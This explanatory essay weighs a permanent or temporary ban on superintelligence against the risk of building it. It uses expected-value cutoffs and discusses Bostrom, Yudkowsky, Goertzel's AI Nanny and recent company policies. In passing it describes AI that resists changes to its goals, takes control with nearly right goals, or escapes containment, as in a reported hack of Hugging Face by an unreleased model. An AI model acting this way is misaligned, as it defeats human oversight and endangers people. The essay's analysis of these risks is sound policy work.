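# Accepting a limited but safe future or risking an uncontrolled one: how to weigh the choice about advanced AI

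## What is being chosen, and how to state it

A government with some power over how artificial intelligence develops has to choose between two kinds of future. It can hold AI at a level people find acceptable, keeping the benefits of the systems it allows but giving up whatever stronger ones might have brought. Or it can let development continue towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking. Superintelligence might lead to an extraordinarily good future, but it might also end human control over what happens next or cause human extinction.

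Legislators have begun to draft laws that would take the first course. Bills in the United States and the United Kingdom seek to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The most prominent American bill comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar. Lawmakers unveiled it on 23 September 2026, and Barrett described its ban as permanent (*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules, and would set prison terms of up to 20 years for evading the prohibitions. Gioino reports that Sanders will try again in January 2027 with a Senate majority behind him (*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026).

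In a Senate floor speech at the start of December, Bernie Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that a safe option exists. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies, and dangerous technologies other than AI keep arriving. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Neither position settles much until someone quantifies the gains, losses and probabilities, which takes a few definitions and one line of algebra.

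### The terms

A limited future is an acceptable future that gives up some or all of what superintelligence could bring, in exchange for safety. An example is a world that keeps its present AI assistants for medicine and programming, under a treaty that forbids anyone to train much stronger ones. How much such a future gives up depends on how capable a system must be before it is forbidden. Sanders and Casar set this threshold low, since their definition covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is well short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

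The uncontrolled path is to keep developing advanced AI without reliable ways to steer or stop it. For example, several companies might race to train stronger systems when none can show that its system would shut down on command. This path is called uncontrolled because it lacks those means of control, but it could still end well.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This follows the definition that Bostrom (2012) made standard in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if everyone survived its arrival. One of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe is "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never comes near the highest level of technology it could have reached. A permanent ban on superintelligence might belong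 in this class, which is awkward for those who favour caution.

Whether a ban on advanced AI counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several definitions and leans towards one on which an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, with immediate extinction as the zero point. She suggests 90% as a possible threshold but calls 50% reasonable too. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban lowered the expected value of the future from 50 to 10. That 80% loss would be an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold. A ban that preserved most of the value would not be one at either threshold, however long it lasted.

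Lock-in is an event after which certain values, institutions or holders of power become practically permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives creating a permanent world government as an example. Both courses risk lock-in, even the limited but safe one, because a government strong enough to enforce a ban everywhere might also be too strong to remove.

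Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A choice with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth 0 has an expected value of 90.

Two moral views disagree about who goes into such a sum. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist now, or will exist anyway, counts. Extinction next year would then be terrible because everyone alive would lose the rest of their life, but the generations that never came to exist would add nothing to the loss. Thornley notes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that these views typically imply that nobody is ever required to create extra people, other things being equal. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too, so the loss would also include everything those generations would have enjoyed. The simplest impersonal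 view is the total view, which *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines as ranking outcomes by the total well-being they contain. Counting future people makes the loss far larger, since Bostrom's 2012 paper estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future human lives, assuming a billion people could live on it sustainably for another billion years.

### The cutoff

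Let S be the value of the limited future. Let V be the value of the risky path if it succeeds, C its value if it ends in existential catastrophe, and p the probability of that catastrophe. Assume that V is greater than S and S greater than C, since otherwise there is no dilemma. The risky path has an expected value of

(1 − p)V + pC.

Treat the limited future as certain for the moment, so that its expected value is simply S. The gamble then has the higher expected value when

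(1 − p)V + pC > S.

Collecting the terms in p turns this into V − p(V − C) > S, and so into p(V − C) < V − S. Because V − C is positive, both sides can be divided by it:

p < (V − S)/(V − C).

The right-hand side is the acceptable-risk cutoff, the probability of catastrophe at which the two options are equally good. The numerator is how much better success is than the limited future, and the denominator is how much better success is than catastrophe.

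The values S = 80, V = 100 and C = 0 are illustrative and come from no source. With these values, the gamble is worth 90 at a 10% risk of catastrophe, which is more than the 80 for the safe option, but only 70 at a 30% risk. The cutoff is a risk of (100 − 80)/(100 − 0), or 20%.

Someone who thinks that life without superintelligence falls far short of what is possible might set S at 10 instead of 80. The cutoff then rises to 90%, so a gamble that will probably end in catastrophe can be the better choice. If S stays at 80 but C falls to −100, the denominator doubles to 200 and the cutoff falls to 10%. If 0 stands for extinction, −100 is something much worse, such as mass suffering that never ends. Two people who both set S at 80 and put the chance of catastrophe at 15% can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still reach opposite policies, because one sets C at 0 and accepts the risk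 while the other sets it at −100 and refuses.

Published arguments about other subjects often have this form. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian controls would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. In the terms used here, S is 95, V is 100 and C is 0, so the cutoff is 5%. The risk without the world government is only 1%, so doing without it is the better choice, with an expected value of 99 compared with 95. The article uses this case to argue against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which would favour the government.

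Bostrom's own 2026 calculation is another example. He measures value in remaining years of life for people now alive. They would have 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if superintelligence brings medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If immediate death for everyone counts as zero, the cutoff is (1,400 − 40)/1,400, or about 97%.

### When the limited future can fail too

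So far the limited future has been a sure thing, which no real future is. A nuclear war could ruin it, or an engineered pandemic, or a secret project that breaks the ban. Let q be the chance that it ends in a worthless outcome, and keep C at 0. The limited future is now worth (1 − q)S, the gamble is worth (1 − p)V, and the gamble comes out ahead when

p < 1 − (1 − q)S/V.

When q is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. The table gives illustrative cutoffs for other values of q, with V set to 100.

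| Chance q that the limited future fails | Cutoff if S = 80 | Cutoff if S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 90% |
| 10% | 28% | 91% |
| 25% | 40% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 95% |

Fragility matters most to people who think well of the limited future, because they have the most to lose if it fails. At S = 80, a one-in-four chance of failure doubles the risk worth taking. The cutoff is higher than q whenever V exceeds S, because if both courses were equally likely to end in ruin, the one with the more valuable outcome would be the better choice. An advocate of the limited future therefore has to show that it is safer than the alternative by a sufficient margin, which requires assessing the risks of both.

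If failure can be worse than worthless, the same correction applies with C in place of 0. If S = 80, V = 100, C = −100 and the limited future has a 10% chance of failing just as badly, the limited future is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100, or 62. The cutoff is then 38/200, or 19%, up from 10% when the limited future could not fail.

Both p and q have to include every route to catastrophe on their respective paths. For example, p includes the risk of a pandemic before superintelligence arrives as well as the risk that the AI itself fails. Counting background dangers only against the limited future is an easy mistake, and it would bias the comparison towards the gamble.

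### What the numbers leave open

The algebra is uncontroversial, but its inputs are disputed, starting with the word "limited", which can mean permanently or for now. The Sanders–Casar bill includes both kinds of limit, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI that ends once the regulator is working. A pause leaves V achievable, so the value of pausing includes part of V. Suppose that launching today carries a 30% risk and that safety work during a pause would reduce it to 10%. With the running numbers, launching now is worth 70, a permanent limit is worth 80, and pausing before launching is worth 90 minus whatever is lost through delay. If that loss is less than 10, pausing is the best of the three. Bostrom therefore separates the choice between now and never from the question of timing. He observes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global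 ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Waiting also has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. That value is lost if lock-in makes the pause permanent, and nobody can be sure in advance whether it will.

The standard way to set a value such as 80 is to use lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Bangkok seems to her exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every value in the running example by four and adding one changes S, V and C to 321, 401 and 1 but leaves the cutoff at 20%.

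Health economists use the same idea to value illness. *Standard gamble* (2016), a reference entry from the York Health Economics Consortium (YHEC), describes a choice between living in a state of ill health for a number of years and taking a gamble that leads to either full health for the same period or immediate death. A respondent who finds the two options equally good when the chance of survival is 75% values that state at 0.75 of full health. The cutoff formula can therefore be used in reverse, to calculate how much a person values what they have from the risk they would accept.

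This is somewhat circular, because anyone who sets S at 80 by the lottery method has already declared 20% to be the largest risk worth taking, and the formula only returns that figure. The answers may also be unreliable. YHEC warns that the method relies on people interpreting complex probabilities and assumes they have no bias towards outcomes that are certain, and a "safe" future is the sort of option that would attract such a bias. The alternative is to count something, as Bostrom counts years of life. This avoids the circularity, but the cutoff then depends heavily on the count. If success lengthened the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the cutoff would drop from 97% to 33%.

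Expected value is the orthodox rule, but it may be the wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* devotes an entire entry to its rivals. The rule values a guaranteed 80 the same as an 80% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of ruin. Plenty of people would take the guarantee, and some would still take it if the risk of ruin were 5%. Some of that caution belongs in the values assigned to outcomes, if each further improvement adds less than the one before. The rest would be risk weighting, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Sanders's "safe than sorry" could reflect either kind of caution, or equally a belief that p is very high.

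Even if everyone accepted the rule, they would not share one scale, because the lottery method gives each person their own zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* entry stresses that without further assumptions nobody can compare such values between people. Counting years of life avoids this problem but shows that people's interests conflict. Suppose success would add 20 years to everybody's life and failure would kill everybody at once. The cutoff is then 20/30, or 67%, for a person with 10 years left and 20/80, or 25%, for a person with 60 years left. At a 40% risk the older person gains from the gamble and the younger one loses, yet a government has to make a single choice for both. Averaging their years would produce one number, but it would assume that a year counts the same whoever lives it and that people not yet born count for nothing.

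## Early arguments for speed, for safety first and for a guardian AI

Writers were arguing about this choice in 1996, three decades before legislators drafted bans. Most of them wrote about the singularity, meaning the creation of intelligence greater than human and whatever follows from it. They expected it to come and thought it could be wonderful, but they disagreed about whether to hurry. Much of the present debate still relies on their reasons.

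### The case for getting there fast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants a global ban, first argued for speed. In November 1996, when he was 17, he announced a new web page to a mailing list. The "Interim Meaning Of Life" he offered in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) was to reach the singularity "as fast as possible".

By 1997 he had an argument for this, which Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, later reconstructed in order to take it apart. It was a calculation of expected value. Let m be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero, so the expected value of building a superintelligence is

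m × (value of building it if life has meaning) + (1 − m) × 0.

The last term vanishes whatever m is, so people can act as though life has meaning. They have argued for millennia about what that meaning is without finding out, so they need a superintelligence to tell them. He assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. When someone objected that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, he replied that either wiping out humanity is the right thing to do, or nothing is right, in which case building the machine is not wrong.

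Yudkowsky's practical arguments were better. *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) argued that somebody would eventually create greater-than-human intelligence whatever safeguards were in place. Other technologies were also becoming more dangerous, above all nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a short, planetwide war. "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence," he wrote, and he preferred the superintelligence to come first because it could at least have a conscience. He argued that delay would leave humanity with the same options later, while many people now alive would die of old age. He put the toll at 150,000 deaths a day and mentioned that all four of his grandparents were living. He also thought the coercion needed for a long delay would drive the work into secrecy, probably in rogue states or terrorist groups.

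These are mostly claims that the limited future is fragile. In the cutoff formula, if nanoweapons will probably destroy a world without superintelligence, q is high, which justifies a high p. Yudkowsky also made a claim about C, the value of catastrophe. He wrote that even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, people might still share the goal of building it, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. Raising C shrinks the formula's denominator and makes even more risk acceptable.

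On 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky announced a strategy based on open-source AI development, with a target date of 2010.

### Why Yudkowsky gave it up

The 1997 argument began to fail over what looked like a detail. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls thinking in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and presumably wanted to stay alive.

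If people have such preferences, the term that vanished is no longer zero. Suppose that m is 50%, that building the machine is worth 50 if it can discover what is right, and that people lose 100 if it cannot, because it then kills them. Building it is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100, or −25. The 1997 version of the sum gives +25 because it leaves out everybody's wish to live.

Yudkowsky did not change course straight away. He started work on a fallback morality for the machine, which he called Friendly AI, as insurance against a case he thought unlikely. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how he conceded his mistake a little at a time and, after each concession, repaired his argument for building AI quickly. He dropped the open-source project but still meant to start programming as soon as his institute had the money.

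In late 2002 he reexamined his 1997 proposals and concluded that they would have killed him along with everyone else. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) gives the rule he drew from this: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He also stopped worrying so much about rivals. Even the most careful project in the world could kill everyone, because the problem is no easier for the best candidate.

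That rule is far stricter than an expected-value cutoff, since it permits almost no risk. It is reasonable if waiting does little harm compared with failing, as Yudkowsky came to think. He and his colleague Nate Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy in their page *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They answer the argument that delay would let our grandparents die by saying that a rogue superintelligence would kill the same grandparents. They would rather speed up medical research, partly with narrow AI, and preserve the brains of those who die in the meantime. This answer depends heavily on p. A reader who puts the risk at 90% will find it decisive, but one who puts it at 5% will still see people dying during the delay whom advanced AI would probably have saved.

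He kept his low opinion of regulation throughout, and in 2008 he still thought that most of the warnings about what governments would do to new technology were more or less correct. But he had changed his mind about the danger, and about whether intelligence automatically brings good values. The account of how this happened relies on his own memory, and he warns that he does not trust his reconstruction of his 1997 reasoning. Documents from 1996 and 2000 do confirm where he started.

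### Futures that are nearly right

Once Yudkowsky stopped expecting a machine to discover morality unaided, he had to say what it should aim at. He answered in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which starts from the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his "volition", which is for box B because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts.

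The proposal applies the same idea to all of humankind. A superintelligence would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. The strength and clarity of preferences would count as well as the number of people who held them, so a strong and settled preference held by 10% of people could cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%. The superintelligence would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

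Yudkowsky wanted to protect humanity from the programmers' mistakes. If a team writes its four best moral principles into a superintelligence and one of them is wrong, the mistake is permanent, because a machine that maximises fixed goals will resist any attempt to change them. Under his scheme, the machine first works out what sort of system humanity would want, then rewrites itself as that system or switches itself off. It also anticipates regret, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." He hoped this would secure an excellent future without anyone having to define excellence correctly at the start.

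He admitted that he was far from achieving it, that the remaining problems might be impossible or ill-defined, and that for all he knew he would scrap the idea in 2005. Somebody would still have to program the method of extrapolation, and small choices in that method could decide whose wishes survive. The proposal describes what V might consist of but does little to reduce p.

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2009) explained in *Value is Fragile* why he thought the target was so small. He asked the reader to imagine a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. It might find the best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether the discovery or friend existed. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Each mind gets almost everything right, but he considers the future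 it would produce close to worthless.

Yudkowsky thinks that at least some human values combine by multiplication rather than addition, though he grants that not every loss would be fatal. If the value of a future were the sum of ten equal parts, a future that lacked one part would keep 90% of its value. If it were the product of ten factors, a future in which one factor was zero would be worth nothing. Even if all values were additive, a powerful optimiser would put all its resources into the goals it has and none into the ones its makers forgot, so the forgotten values would tend to be missing from the world.

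The essay states this conclusion more than it proves it. Yudkowsky says that the defence rests on about three quarters of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The examples show that such futures are conceivable, but they don't establish how likely a real AI would be to produce one.

Eight days before that essay, he published a short story, *Failed Utopia #4-2*, about a milder failure. An AI whose maker got its goals almost right moves all men to Mars and all women to Venus, and gives each of them a companion designed to suit them perfectly. The main character, separated from his wife, is horrified. The AI is trying to make people happy, and by some measures it may succeed.

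Near misses complicate the calculation, because they are neither the success V nor the catastrophe C. Let r be the probability of a nearly right future and N its value. The gamble is then worth

(1 − p − r)V + rN + pC.

Suppose that V, S and C are still 100, 80 and 0, and that p is 10% and r is 20%. If a near miss is worth 90, the gamble is worth 70 + 18 + 0, or 88, which is more than the limited future. If a near miss is worth 10, the gamble is worth 72, which is less. The chance of extinction is the same in both cases, so if Yudkowsky is right about fragility, an estimate of "the risk from AI" that counts only extinction could badly mislead a government.

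### Astronomical waste

While Yudkowsky was changing his mind, Nick Bostrom made a more general argument about speed and safety. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he starts with the loss caused by delay, which he measures in lives that an advanced civilisation could have supported.

He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. Each star could power about 10^42 computer operations per second with technology that he thinks others have made a strong case for. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations per second or fewer, so the supercluster could run 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17, or 10^38, simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay forgoes 10^38 lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay forgoes roughly 10^29 potential lives.

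Readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person can use his more conservative figure. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would still mean more than 10^13 lives lost.

These numbers seem to imply that a utilitarian who wants as much total welfare as possible should favour speed. Advancing technology enough to start colonisation one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could. Bostrom notes that many other moral views have the same implication, provided that they count each extra happy life and do not heavily discount the future.

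He then argues that the haste is a mistake, because delay loses only part of the future and existential catastrophe loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human decisions can shift the date of colonisation by years or decades at most. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

That figure follows from simple proportions. If the usable future lasts T years and every year is equally valuable, a delay of d years loses d/T of its value, and one percentage point of risk loses about 0.01 of it in expectation. The two losses are equal when d is about 0.01 × T, which is 10 million years if T is one billion. Bostrom concludes that a standard utilitarian should replace the instruction to maximise expected utility with "Minimize existential risk!"

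The same proportions can be applied to a pause on AI, though Bostrom does not do this in the paper. A 50-year pause uses up 50 of a billion years, or one part in 20 million, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than that tiny amount. But if the pause has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a permanent ban, the expected loss from that risk is twenty times the loss from the 50-year delay. On this view, the length of a pause hardly matters compared with whether it reduces the total risk and whether it ends.

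If the alternative is never building superintelligence, the paper that people cite for caution supports a much more reckless choice. Its figure of 10^38 lives per century gives 10^45 lives over a billion years. Bostrom later estimated, as the last section mentioned, that the Earth alone could support 10^16. If V is 10^45, S is 10^16 and extinction is worth zero, the acceptable-risk cutoff is below 100% by only one part in 10^29. A total utilitarian who trusted the numbers, and who had to choose between staying on Earth for ever and the gamble, would take the gamble at almost any odds. Many people will treat this as a reason to distrust the numbers or the decision rule applied to them. Yudkowsky's Lifespan Dilemma, a 2009 puzzle in which a series of attractive bets on a longer life leads to near-certain death, raises the same problem.

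All of this assumes that possible people count. Bostrom also asks what a person-affecting utilitarian, who does not count them, should do. If nobody alive when he wrote would live long enough to benefit from colonising space, extinction would deprive each of those six billion people of about 40 years of life. He treats that as one very large disaster among others, such as poverty, hunger and disease, and says there is no easy answer about where to put one's efforts.

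The answer changes if some living people might survive to enjoy the benefits. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%, given how poor technological forecasts have been. The benefit could be billions of years of life with greatly expanded abilities. He sees no clear reason why extra healthy life and mental capacity must lose their value the way extra money does for a person who is already rich. Even a small chance of so large a benefit could then dominate the calculation.

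Such a person could miss the benefits by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. Bostrom finds that she must therefore balance speed against safety, whereas the total utilitarian should choose safety whenever the two conflict. In a rough calculation using Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people died each year, or 0.9% of the six billion then alive. If all of them would otherwise have lived to share the benefits, a year's delay had to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile for people then alive. A reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of about one year for them and 10 million years for the total utilitarian. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing examines the person-affecting view in detail.

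### When the limited future is the catastrophe

"Minimize existential risk!" sounds like an argument for stopping, but Bostrom's lists of existential catastrophes have always included futures in which everybody survives.

His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorted the possibilities into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In the paper that introduced the standard definition, circulated in 2012 and published in a journal in 2013, he replaced these with four plainer classes. The new classes are based on technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest anyone could feasibly achieve. The two lists match only roughly, and the examples in the last column are illustrations.

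| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest term in 2002 | How it might arise from decisions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Bang | A rogue AI kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Crunch | A ban that nobody can ever lift stops technology far short of its limits |
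| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismal form that nobody can repair | Shriek | A superintelligence with nearly right goals takes control |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Whimper | A society that began well slowly abandons what made it good |

Yudkowsky's near misses count as flawed realisation if they are bad enough. The worry that a permanent ban would amount to stagnation goes back to 2002, when Bostrom listed a misguided world government that stops technological progress as an example of a crunch. A temporary pause of any length would not count as stagnation, because humanity could still reach maturity afterwards. A ban on AI alone would not count either if people could reach maturity another way.

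In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also stated maxipok for the first time: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is "any outcome that avoids existential disaster". He acknowledged that there are moral aims besides preventing global disaster.

In the running example from the last section, launching at once carries a 30% risk and so has a 70% chance of an okay outcome. Pausing for safety work and then launching raises the chance to 90%. A permanent ban that amounts to stagnation has no chance, however pleasant life under it may be. Maxipok therefore ranks the pause first and, despite its reputation for caution, ranks the permanent ban last, below a gamble that might kill everyone. Someone who values the limited future at 80 out of 100 will find that ordering absurd. The fault is that maxipok divides outcomes only into okay and not okay, which puts comfortable stagnation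 in the same category as extinction. The 2026 case against maxipok mentioned earlier includes the corresponding objection that the rule treats okay outcomes of very different value as equal.

Advocates of a permanent limit therefore cannot simply cite Bostrom's concern about existential risk. They have to reject his classification, or argue that a good life for many generations is worth far more than his word "stagnation" suggests.

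### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who was trying to build human-level AI, wanted to delay the singularity without stopping technology or waiting for a solution to Yudkowsky's problem. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed a machine that would look after people while humanity matured.

Goertzel arrived at the idea of a guardian AI by rejecting the alternatives. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, favoured giving up only the most dangerous lines of research, but Goertzel doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce this as the means of destruction became cheaper. Bill Joy and others wanted much broader restraint. Goertzel replied that if the United States stopped work on AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would treat this as an opportunity. He thought the kind of Friendly AI that Yudkowsky wanted was well beyond existing science.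 He also considered a permanent or very long halt to new technology undesirable in itself, and said this was the only value judgement among his premises.

The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and practical scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, against rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was arbitrary.

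The Nanny would delay the leap to vastly superhuman intelligence while medicine and prosperity continued to advance, which answers the strongest person-affecting argument for haste. When a critic pointed out that people might learn how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years and then have to wait another 180, Goertzel replied that nobody would be dying in the interim. If the Nanny worked, S would be high and living people would lose very little by waiting a long time.

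The handover is a weaker point, because a fixed date takes no account of whether anyone has solved the problem by then. Goertzel suggested that if they had not, people could restart the Nanny for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control. If people did this often enough, the delay would become permanent. Goertzel (2012) allowed for this in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describing a Nanny that might either delay the singularity or prevent it forever. He presented it as one way a prediction by the philosopher David Chalmers might come true. Chalmers had suggested that if no singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or machines will have lost the will to bring it about.

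Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at Yudkowsky's institute, raised the most damaging objection. According to a summary on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, they argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. If they are right, a Nanny would not give researchers more time to solve those problems, because researchers would have to solve most of them before they could build it.

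Goertzel's own list of goals supports them. The Nanny has to predict what better-informed people would want in order to avoid whatever most people would oppose if they knew about it, which is a modest version of extrapolated volition. It also needs a sound idea of what makes a death voluntary in order to abolish involuntary death. Goertzel wanted it to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its instructions, but he conceded that it might misread that instruction too.

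Goertzel had already considered a stronger version of the objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI, and he found it wholly implausible. He thought the main difficulty was keeping a machine's goals fixed while it rewrote itself into something vastly more intelligent. The Nanny would not rewrite itself in that way, so its builders could avoid the problem. Yudkowsky had taken the opposite view in 2004. He thought that keeping goals stable under self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was specifying any goal that would not lead the machine to wipe out the human species. Limiting the Nanny's intelligence does not make such a goal easier to specify, and a machine with robots and cameras everywhere could do terrible damage with a bad one. Whether the Nanny is a real shortcut therefore depends on which of them was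 right about the main difficulty.

Goertzel called the plan odious, as he thought government was, and said that as a nonconformist he disliked it himself. He did not claim it was safe, and his entire reply to the worry that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after switching the Nanny on was "Oops." He insisted that the plan be judged against the alternatives, and asked critics to name a realistic one that was less odious.

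The comparison he asked for must include the risks of two launches, the Nanny's and its successor's. Suppose again that launching a superintelligence now carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that two centuries of protected research would reduce this to 10%. If launching the Nanny also carries a 10% risk, the chance of surviving both launches is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, compared with 70% for launching a superintelligence now. The two plans are equally safe when the Nanny's risk is about 22%. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection implies that the Nanny's risk would be close to the 30% of a full superintelligence, because its builders would face nearly the same unsolved problems. At 30%, the chance of surviving both launches falls to 63%.

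## Listing the options and checking whether the limited one would hold

Goertzel challenged critics of his AI Nanny to name a realistic alternative that was less odious. Campaigners, companies and philosophers have since proposed several that don't need an AI to enforce the limit. The proposals differ in what people would give up, who would enforce the limit and how it would end. Those details largely determine q, the chance that a limited future fails. They also determine whether people could still reach V, the value of a successful superintelligence, later.

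### Forms of limited future

Yudkowsky and Soares want the strictest limit. Bostrom summarises their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as proposing that nations enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. People would keep narrow AI and ordinary medical research but forgo whatever smarter-than-human machines could add. The ban would have no end date, although they say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created such machines. Bostrom reports that they suggest genetically engineering a team of geniuses to help the world through the eventual transition. Even if geneticists could produce such people today, the children would need about twenty years to grow up, so the ban would probably have to last for decades.

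The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. People would give up much the same things as under an open-ended ban, perhaps for less time. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or judge whether the conditions were met. There is also no agreed threshold for "broad consensus." If a tenth of the relevant scientists could block a consensus, the ban might never end, and if a bare majority were enough, scientists who work for AI companies might be able to end it early.

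Governments or companies could also let AI development continue but restrict the kinds of AI that developers may build. Developers could build only narrow systems, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins and another that plans deliveries, or they could build general systems that always defer to people. Microsoft has chosen the second approach. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft meant to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide the company's models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Its models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

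Users would lose some performance under this code, because an obedient model sometimes has to stop. Microsoft would enforce the code on itself and could rewrite it at any time. The company expects to build superintelligence under these rules, so it is limiting its models' independence but not their power. The world might get most of V if the control worked, but would end up on the uncontrolled path if it failed.

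Some staff at the leading AI companies are debating whether to reserve the most powerful future models for use inside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources who know of these debates, reports that many employees no longer believe anyone can safely release the most powerful internal models. Some people inside and outside the companies question whether to train new ones at all. Under an internal-only limit, the public would lose direct access to the best models but could still get some benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. Executives would enforce the limit and could lift it whenever they liked, and employees told Mills they fear that those executives will put profits before safety.

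OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company may slow down or hold back even when this costs it money, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's objection is a good one, since Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Keeping a model internal stops customers from misusing it, but it does much less to protect against a model that its own makers can't contain, and it leaves a few companies with tools that nobody else has.

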